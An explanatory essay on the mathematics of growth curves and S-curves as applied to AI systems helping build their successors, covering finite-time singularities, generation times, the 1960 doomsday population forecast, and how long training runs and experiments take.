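# S-curves and frictions: why fast growth usually slows, and what could slow the automation of AI research

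## Growth curves and the loop in which AI improves AI

Some quantities grow faster the larger they already are. Bacteria divide, so a colony with twice as many cells adds twice as many in the next hour, and savings earn interest on earlier interest. A process like this, whose output becomes its input, is a feedback loop. Research on artificial intelligence may now be one too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If that code helps produce a better system, and the better system writes better code, AI progress builds on itself as the colony's growth does.

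A colony of microbes in a dish soon grows more slowly because its sugar runs out. Anything that slows growth in this way is a friction. How fast AI can improve AI depends on how strong the loop is and on which frictions act on it.

### Four curves

Call the growing quantity A, and write dA/dt for its speed, the amount it gains per unit of time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from one short equation that covers most of the cases:

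dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the current level of A affects its growth rate. If r = 0, there is no feedback and A grows in a straight line. If r = 1, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA, so A grows at a rate proportional to its size, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its growth rate, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. The logistic curve, or S-curve, needs one more term, which barely slows growth while A is small and stops it once A reaches a ceiling.

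In the table every curve starts at 1 with k = 0.1 per year. The hyperbolic curve has r = 2 and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | none | 6.95 |
| 40 | 5 | 54.6 | none | 35.5 |
| 60 | 7 | 403 | none | 80.3 |
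| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | none | 99.6 |

The hyperbolic column has no values after year 10 because the curve passes every finite number before then. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The date is very sensitive to r. It would fall in year 20 with r = 1.5 and in year 100 with r = 1.1. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach one. The usual view is that a hyperbola might fit some stretch of the path well and then stop fitting.

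A percentage growth rate is the gain over a period divided by the level at the start. An index that goes from 50 to 60 in a year has grown by 20 per cent. If it gains another 10 points the next year, the rate drops to about 17 per cent because it started from a higher level. Straight-line growth therefore always slows in percentage terms.

Doubling time is an easier way to picture the same information. The exponential curve in the table takes 6.9 years to double, whether from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to go from 1 to 2, then two and a half to reach 4, then one and a quarter to reach 8. The logistic curve takes about seven years for its first doubling and eleven to go from 25 to 50, and it never reaches 100.

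Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is one example, but others are less extreme. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued for ever, the measure would eventually overtake any exponential curve but, unlike hyperbolic growth, would still have a finite value on every date.

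The last concept is elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more researchers yields half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises discoveries by only 41 per cent. The exponent r above is also an elasticity, because a one per cent rise in A changes the speed at which A grows by r per cent. As A rises, its percentage growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the second case "fizzling out", although A itself goes on growing.

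The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, as Ord notes, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

### One turn of the loop

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, run the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

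A typical turn of the loop starts when a person or an AI system has an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the model's architecture. Somebody turns the idea into code, and experiments test it, usually at a smaller scale than the final product. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the work in this stage: debugging, generating or collecting datasets, spreading a large experiment over many machines, watching it for signs of failure, and analysing the results. Ideas that pass these tests go into a full training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The company then evaluates the new model and, if it is better at research than the old one, uses it for the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

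Some loops are much shorter because they don't require training a new model from scratch. For example, an AI system can help fine-tune an existing model or rewrite its harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its tasks. Loops that depend on better chip designs are far longer. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a software improvement almost at once. Most of the recent argument is therefore about software.

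The loop has five main inputs, which Cunningham and colleagues place at two stages. Human researchers, AI labour and experimental compute go into finding better algorithms. Those algorithms, along with training compute and data, go into making a capable model. AI labour also needs inference compute, the computing power that runs a model after training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, warns against lumping the three kinds of compute together. More inference compute allows more automated researchers to run, but it does not guarantee enough experimental compute to test their ideas or enough training compute to train the models they design.

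The research mostly improves algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

They also calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If one per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and one per cent more capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.8 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. A low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop, however high the others are.

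### Good's "unquestionably"

The idea that such a loop must run away long predates any system that could take part in it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

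Given the definition, the first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, but the final step, to an explosion, does not follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good says it can, yet even an infinite series of them levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. The argument therefore needs a further premise about the size of each improvement.

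In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) quotes it in a survey of the field's vocabulary. Even if the thesis is true, successive improvements can shrink if each machine is 10 per cent better at design but the next improvement is 20 per cent harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues object more generally that an explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as chips for testing designs, holds up the loop.

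The speed of growth also depends on generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Good's argument leaves out. A series of large steps that each take a decade would hardly look like an explosion.

Good may still be right about what could happen. Chan and colleagues argue that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a vast increase in research labour ought to matter too. That is a decent reason to expect some speed-up, but whether the speed-up compounds is an empirical question, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

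### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Good's process is now called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term to mean different things. In a 2007 passage quoted by Cunningham, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used it for an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Anthropic uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, means a chain in which each AI system creates a better one. Ord applies the term very broadly, including to cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon die away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate.

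Whether the loop has started depends on the definition. The loop has started under Ord's definition, since AI has been helping in small ways to build AI for years, but it had not started under Anthropic's by June 2026.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses two common misreadings of recursive improvement. Recursive improvement can happen in a whole organisation of people, AI agents and machines, without requiring a single program that rewrites its own code. And if AI does a growing share of the work, that does not by itself show a sustained process of improvement.

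The term "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that grow to infinity in finite time. The first could easily happen without the second.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a more useful term, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt to avoid this confusion. It means AI progress that would keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and chips stopped growing. Suppose a laboratory's models double in capability every year, until AI assistance cuts the doubling time to six months, where it stays. Progress is now twice as fast, but it is still ordinary exponential growth. If the doubling time instead keeps falling, but only because the laboratory buys three times as many chips each year, progress is accelerating. The acceleration is not self-sustaining,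 however, because the doubling time would stop falling if staff and chips were held fixed.

The definition does not require full automation, and full automation would not guarantee that the condition holds. The acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" if AI is good at improving some parts of model training and poor at improving others.

### What a friction does to the curve

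Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. Each friction can affect the growth curve in one of three ways, and this effect is what matters for a forecast. For example, a capability index that starts at 1 and doubles every year would reach 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten if nothing slowed it.

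A one-off delay shifts the rest of the curve to the right. If all work stops for one of those years and then resumes at the old pace, the index is at 512 after ten years, and it reaches 1,024 and every later level one year late.

With a lower growth rate, the lag keeps widening. If the doubling time rises from 12 months to 18, the index is at about 102 after ten years. It is two and a half years late in reaching 32 and five years late in reaching 1,024.

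A ceiling limits the level that growth can reach. If the index follows a logistic path with a ceiling of 200, it reaches 28 after five years, not far below the 32 it would reach without a ceiling. After ten years it is at 167, and it never reaches the 1,024 that unhindered growth would have produced by then. Some parts of AI development clearly have ceilings like this. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if the low-level routines that run on a chip already use 50 per cent of its capacity, they can improve by at most a factor of two.

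A friction can limit how fast AI improves without limiting how capable it eventually becomes. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of it. Suppose review takes a tenth of the time in every project and AI makes everything else instantaneous. Research then runs ten times faster and cannot speed up further, but capability can keep rising as long as there is something left to discover.

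The same cause can also have different effects. A chip shortage merely delays growth if a new factory opens and supply catches up to its old path. If supply keeps growing but more slowly than before, the growth rate falls. Growth reaches a ceiling only if supply stops growing altogether and nothing else, including better algorithms, can replace the missing chips.

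## How limits turn fast growth into an S-curve

The simplest kind of ceiling comes from a resource that runs out. Take the microbes in a dish again, and suppose that each new cell uses up the same amount of sugar and that the dish holds enough for K cells. When the colony has A cells, it has eaten a fraction A/K of the sugar, so 1 − A/K is left. Suppose also that cells divide at a rate k when sugar is plentiful, and that this rate falls in proportion to the sugar remaining. Growth per cell is then k(1 − A/K). Multiplying by the number of cells gives the logistic equation:

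dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The bracket is the damping term that turns an exponential into an S-curve.

The equation looks awkward to solve, but there is a shortcut, which is to follow the ratio of eaten sugar to remaining sugar, u = A/(K − A). Differentiating u and substituting the logistic equation leaves du/dt = ku. The ratio therefore grows exponentially for ever, even while the colony levels off. Turning u back into A gives the size of the colony at any time t, if it starts at A₀:

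A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) e^(−kt))

### How much time a higher ceiling buys

The ratio u rises from 1/9 at 10 per cent of the ceiling to 1 at the inflection point, where A is half of K and the colony adds cells fastest. This ninefold increase takes (ln 9)/k, or about 3.2 times the initial doubling time of (ln 2)/k. The table follows a logistic curve from 1 per cent of its ceiling, and the third column assumes that the quantity at first doubles every four months.

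| Share of ceiling | Initial doubling times elapsed | Months elapsed | Percentage growth rate, relative to k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 14 | 90% |
| 50% | 6.6 | 27 | 50% |
| 90% | 9.8 | 39 | 10% |
| 99% | 13.3 | 53 | 1% |

By the inflection point the percentage growth rate has already halved, although growth in absolute terms has never been faster.

In this formula, the height of the ceiling has little effect on the date of the bend. If A is still far below K, a ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point by ln 10/k, or 3.3 doubling times. With a doubling time of four months, that is about 13 months. A ceiling a thousand times higher delays it by three times as much, roughly 40 months. So two people who disagree by a factor of a thousand about the final level may disagree by only three or four years about when growth will start to flatten. Equally, someone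 who misjudges the date by three or four years may have misjudged the final level by a factor of a thousand.

### The same brake on a hyperbola

Hyperbolic growth bends too. Multiply its equation, with r = 2, by the same bracket:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

Without the brake, this is the hyperbolic curve tabulated earlier, with k = 0.1 per year and a singularity in year 10. With a ceiling of 100, the curve stays finite in year 10. It reaches half its ceiling after 10.3 years and 90 per cent of it less than four months later. A logistic curve with the same k and K needs 46 years to reach half its ceiling and another 22 to reach 90 per cent. The damped hyperbola is still an S-curve in the loose sense, but it is lopsided. Growth is fastest at two thirds of the ceiling, and almost all of it happens in the last year before the curve levels off.

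Raising the ceiling to 1,000 barely changes the date. The curve reaches half of the higher ceiling slightly sooner, after 10.05 years, because a more distant ceiling slows its growth less.

Ord reaches the same result with a slightly different damping term, which starts near zero and eventually cancels the growth. He adds that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, but may still describe most of the growth if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

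### The population that was to become infinite in 2026

The best historical test of hyperbolic growth began on 4 November 1960, when *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve went to infinity on the date in the title.

They knew about the logistic curve and had a reason for not using it. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People communicate and form coalitions, and a big enough coalition can act almost as a single player against nature. More people might then mean better tools, safer lives and faster growth per head. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit by least squares:

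N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. Written as dA/dt = kA^r, the fit has an r of almost exactly 2, so the percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to the population. Each doubling takes about half the time left before that date.

The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over two thousand years and a margin on the date of five and a half years either way. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same formula and the population figures of his day to get the date right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Some commentators took the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to the population fears of the day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), but TIME described von Foerster's equations as "earnest and scholarly".

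The forecast held up well for three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

The growth rate had peaked long before that, in 1963, at 2.3 per cent a year, according to Our World in Data. The formula gives only about 1.6 per cent for that year, so the population moved ahead of the formula's curve, which hid the slowdown for a generation. From about 1984, the formula required faster growth than the 1963 peak, while the real rate was falling. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the visible break between the data and the curve at around 2000.

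Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83 per cent a year. That implies about 8.33 billion on 13 November. The formula gives about 470 billion for 1 July and no finite number for 13 November.

Population growth stopped accelerating because one step in the feedback loop behind it failed. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord cites, found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population over about a million years. The usual explanation is that more people produce more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. The demographic transition broke the second step. As countries grew richer and healthier, death rates fell first and then birth rates did too, because parents chose to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but the extra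 wealth no longer led to more people.

Famine had little to do with the slowdown. TIME reported in 1960 that the United States had a burdensome crop surplus and that food technology in advanced countries was well ahead of population. Von Foerster and his co-authors had argued that the world could leave the curve only deliberately, by cutting its birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Some governments pushed for smaller families, but nobody built the worldwide control system that von Foerster and his co-authors had in mind.

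*Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a ceiling to the model using the logistic damping term (Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in the nineteenth century). The corrected curve fits reasonably well, but that doesn't show that the world was running out of anything. The damping term would look the same whether people were starving or buying contraceptives, and a forecaster in 1960 who looked only for a shortage of food or land would have missed the actual friction. The data also did not fix the date of the singularity very firmly. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with the singularity moved to about 2100 and a slightly different exponent.

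The world's population may not settle at a ceiling either. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline.

### One S-curve after another

Performance can keep improving after one technology reaches its ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on AI forecasting, gives the example of the airspeed record, which passed through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. The essay attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better, not to a law of physics.

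The shape of the whole series depends on how high each new curve goes and how soon it arrives. Suppose each technology has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and takes over ten years later. Growth then comes in steps that follow an exponential trend with a doubling time of about three years. If the intervals instead keep halving, from ten years to five to two and a half, infinitely many technologies fit into 20 years and the series approaches a finite-time singularity. Or each new technology may bring a smaller gain than the one before, perhaps because ideas get harder to find. The series can then level off, so that the S-curves add up to one large S-curve.

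In a 2007 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that wages, patents and other products of social contact grow faster than population. The elasticity is around 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much. In their equation for urban growth, an elasticity above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity, which means that the population would become infinite at a finite date. A city with finite resources can't reach that point, and in the model it runs short and stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation resets the conditions and starts a new cycle of growth. A larger city reaches its next crisis sooner, so the intervals between innovations have to keep shrinking.

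Escaping a singularity this way requires innovation to speed up without limit. If there is any minimum time in which people can invent and adopt something new, the cycle must eventually break. The evidence for the cycle is also weaker than the evidence for the elasticity, because comparing large and small cities in the same year does not show that one city will follow the same relationship as it grows.

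The inventor Ray Kurzweil was optimistic about stacked curves because he expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one reached its limits. In his 2001 essay on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, he traced computing power per dollar through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology had its own limits, but computing power per dollar kept growing, and Kurzweil thought its growth rate was rising too.

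Ord found that Kurzweil, despite his association with the word "singularity", preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, which gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. Kurzweil did not expect a literal infinity because he thought infinite knowledge was hard to get "from a finite world".

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, thought the stack was itself the lower half of an S-curve. In 2002 he published a fit to a list of milestones from the history of the universe, life and human society, and concluded that the pace of change was near its maximum and would soon begin to fall. In a later book, Kurzweil used Modis's milestones as evidence that change was still accelerating.

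The milestones can't show whether progress is exponential or logistic, because the early part of a logistic curve has nearly the same shape as an exponential. People who list the great events of history also tend to remember more of the recent ones, which makes change seem to accelerate whether or not it does. Kurzweil is right that the limit of one technology need not be the limit of the next, but a successor may not arrive. Ramjets had a limit, for example, and nobody was willing to pay for what came after them.

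### Where AI could level off

For AI, Ord lists six places where growth might saturate:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
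- The hardware paradigm may run out, because the best possible silicon chip could be far worse than physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm may run out in the same way if even an ideal neural network makes poor use of its computing power.
- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn, especially knowledge that people never write down or that depends on context.
- Progress may stall earlier than any of this because of weaknesses in the AI that starts the process.

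These limits differ in how easily they can be overcome. A limit on silicon or neural networks, like the limit on propellers, holds until somebody finds a replacement. New data can raise the limit on data. A shortage of energy and matter in the solar system would be much harder to get round, but it is too far off to matter much in the coming decades. The lowest limits matter most for a forecast of the next few years, and they are also the ones that a new technology might remove.

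Many models of research assume, for mathematical convenience, that improvements get harder by a smooth power law. Ord points out that diminishing returns of this kind can slow growth but never stop it, so an early stall is easy to overlook. A real system might grow so large and complicated that each change breaks as much as it fixes, and progress could then stop well short of the best possible design. If so, two AI projects with different starting points might plateau at different levels.

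Ord also considers a cap on the speed of growth, which would turn hyperbolic growth into linear or exponential growth. He thinks such a cap is likely because each round of improvement probably takes some minimum time.

A ceiling may also come from how progress is measured. The share of questions that a system answers correctly cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has to level off. The average time between the system's mistakes has no maximum, and Ord shows that it can go to infinity just as the score reaches 100 per cent. The same system would then show a plateau on one graph and a singularity on the other.

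### A ceiling, but how high?

The general argument for an S-curve is that the world is finite, so nothing in it can grow forever, and AI progress must level off. This is sound, at least for any measure that would need endless resources to keep rising. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) formalizes the argument by deriving conditions under which limits on electrical power, cooling, memory and bandwidth rule out infinite capability in finite time. But a finite limit can still be very high, such as a million times today's level.

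How much an S-curve would slow AI before it reaches the human level depends on how high the ceiling is. On a logistic curve that starts from a low level, the shortfall from a pure exponential equals the share of the ceiling reached so far. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the curve is 10 per cent below the exponential. Suppose, for illustration, that some scale puts human research ability at 1 and the ceiling for AI at 1,000. AI would reach the human level at a thousandth of the ceiling, when its path was only 0.1 per cent below the exponential. Growth would slow noticeably only after AI had passed the human level, which is the event that most people are worried about. If the ceiling were 2, AI would reach the human level at the inflection point, and if it were 0.8, AI would never reach that level.

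The fact that the world is finite means growth has a limit, but it does not determine whether that limit is 0.8 or 1,000. Chess programs passed the best human players and kept improving, so human ability is not a natural stopping point in every field. But chess is unusually easy to practise and score, so the result may not carry over to research, where a good idea can take months to test.

Growth doesn't have to continue forever to change the world. There were about a billion people in 1800. If the United Nations projection is right, the population will have multiplied tenfold by the time it peaks, and the levelling-off will not undo the cities, farms and emissions that came with the growth.

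Population also shows how hard it is to predict when growth will stop, even with censuses and two centuries of theory. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates an 80 per cent chance that the world's population will peak before 2100, up from about 30 per cent in the estimate ten years earlier. Forecasters in other fields have often predicted a plateau too early, but population forecasters were too slow to expect one because birth rates in some of the largest countries fell faster than they had anticipated.

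Astral Codex Ten argues that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. Forecasters can hope to predict an epidemic's S-curve because they can estimate how fast the disease spreads and how many people are left to infect. Similarly, someone who forecasts that AI will level off soon needs to name an input that is running out, estimate how much is left, and give a reason to think that nothing will replace it. Someone who forecasts that AI will level off far above human ability needs to show that the inputs will last until then.

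## How long one round of improvement takes

All the curves so far come from equations in which A affects its own growth at every instant. That is a good approximation for a colony of microbes, because some cell is always dividing. But an AI model can't help build its successor until its own training is finished, so the feedback arrives in steps. Much of Ord's paper is about the difference this makes.

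He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

### Why steps of a fixed length never reach infinity

The hyperbolic curve tabulated earlier, dA/dt = 0.1A², goes from 1 to infinity in ten years. If each improved system instead takes a year to build, and A rises by 0.1A² at the end of each year, A is only 6.1 in year 10. It reaches about 400 in year 14 and 26 million in year 16. Anybody living through that would call it an explosion, but A is still finite on every date. Bigger steps don't change this, because only a finite number of steps fit before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

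A finite-time singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink, and Ord works out how fast. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. His theorem is:

A(t) has a finite-time singularity if and only if Σ Tₙ converges and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to infinity.

The first sum is the total time that an endless series of rounds would take. If it converges, infinitely many rounds would finish before a definite date. The second sum is the total gain from all those rounds, and it must have no upper limit.

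Both conditions are necessary for a singularity. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is finite (about 100 years), and gains of only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to take A to infinity by then. The size of the gains hardly matters compared with how fast the rounds get shorter, as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly.

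In the smooth equations, growth can also be super-exponential without becoming infinite, but only in a narrow range of cases. The standard example is dA/dt = kA log A, the equation Kurzweil preferred. Dividing both sides by A shows that log A grows at the rate k log A, so log A grows exponentially. Suppose A starts at 10 and k is such that log A doubles every year. Then A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, so the number of zeros doubles each year but is always finite.

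The doubling times lead to the same conclusion. Under this equation, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and those times add up without limit, whereas on the hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord suggests that the equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, making the total proportional to A log A. In a model with steps of fixed length, any sufficiently strong feedback produces super-exponential growth without a singularity, so no such special case is necessary.

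### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which the generation time does shrink fast enough. Chips had been doubling in speed about every two years, thanks to the work of human researchers. Suppose AI researchers take over this work and run on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on:

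2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The chips are infinitely fast at the end of year four. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the chips don't need to improve exponentially. According to Ord, their speed only needs to grow with the square of the number of generations, though growth in proportion to the number of generations is too slow.

The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that nothing else takes time. Ord points out that each doubling has in fact needed more labour and capital than the last, and that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

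Suppose no cycle can take less than three months. The doublings then come in months 24, 36, 42, 45 and 48. The process matches Solomonoff's until month 45. By month 48, when his chips become infinitely fast, the chips in this version are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. The table repeats the calculation for other minimum cycle times.

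| Shortest possible cycle | Speed at month 48 | Speed at month 60 | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 16 | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 | 4,096-fold |
| None | infinite | none | none |

The minimum cycle time makes little difference at month 48 but an enormous one a year later. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the minimum is a month or a year, not just that there must be one.

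### From human speed to machine speed

Ord, who expects some minimum generation time, sketches an intelligence explosion in four phases. First, human researchers drive exponential growth at their own speed. Then AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and the growth rate climbs, making this the only phase of super-exponential growth. Once the generation time stops falling, growth is exponential again, though much faster than before. Finally, A nears whatever ceiling applies and levels off.

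This sequence assumes that every round multiplies A by about the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth in the third phase is linear. If the percentage gain per round keeps rising, growth stays super-exponential even at the minimum generation time, as in the example with yearly steps. A minimum generation time always prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time, but it caps the growth rate only if something also caps the percentage gain per round. Ord finds the constant factor plausible, and it is a natural starting point, but nobody has measured it.

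### How long the steps take now

The slowest regular step in the software loop is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, puts a realistic pretraining run at about 90 days on 4,096 chips. The research organisation Epoch AI, commenting under *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, also gives up to 90 days for recent large runs, citing Meta's Llama 3.

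Each round of improvement has been taking longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects training times to stop growing around 2027, at roughly nine months, because longer runs would no longer be worthwhile.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate the longest sensible training run. A company that wants the best possible model by some deadline can start now and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If those improve at a combined rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline has a value proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, so g is about 1.4 and the longest sensible run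 is 8.6 months.

The same formula implies that runs should get shorter if AI speeds up research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and chips kept improving at the old rate, 1/g would fall to about a month. A company that insisted on a nine-month run would finish with a model that rivals had already overtaken. Today's run lengths are therefore partly a choice, and a poor guide to how short runs could be. The formula covers only which run length is most worthwhile, and can't be used to work out how short a run could get before engineers were unable to spread the work over enough chips.

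After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Academic reinforcement learning runs are much shorter than frontier pretraining. The runs in *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) took about seven days for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and around ten days for models with 7 and 32 billion. A smaller experiment in *Frontier Learning* (2026) took a little over a day.

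Longer attempts can slow a round of learning, because chips can sit idle while the slowest answers in a batch finish. The method in *Anti-Length Shift* saves time partly by discouraging overlong answers. If companies train models on tasks that take an AI hours or days, the length of the attempts could set a minimum time for each round. Starting new attempts before the old ones have finished would avoid some of this delay, but the model would then learn from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself.

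Experiments vary in length more than any other step. In *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), an AI system searches for better model architectures by testing its ideas on small models. The smallest train in minutes, and the largest, with 125 million parameters, train in roughly one to four hours. The full search involves nearly 1,600 runs and would take an estimated 5 to 28 days on one machine with eight chips.

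Larger tests take longer. For *Register Always Matters* (2025), which compares kinds of training text, researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters for about 84 hours each. Evaluating one saved version of a model took 20 minutes. They had 19 models with 50 saved versions each, and with enough chips all 950 evaluations could have run at once. More chips don't help nearly as much when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Ten 84-hour experiments in a row take five weeks, even if the researcher spends no time thinking between them.

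Hardware loops are slower still because they include years of manufacturing and construction. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Hardware loops may also get longer. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between ordering the hardware and using it.

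### Frequent releases are not short generations

Release dates are public, but they don't necessarily show how long the whole loop takes. Xinzhiyuan's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Mark Sullivan's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), an Arabic version of his article on frequent model releases, reports that Anthropic's average time between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51.

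Many of these models, as Sullivan says, are cheaper or repackaged versions of earlier flagships, and the gap between entirely new ones has barely changed this year at either company. The release dates Xinzhiyuan lists for Anthropic's Opus models don't show a speed-up either. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Opus 5 came out 57 days later on 24 July, and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after that on 22 September.

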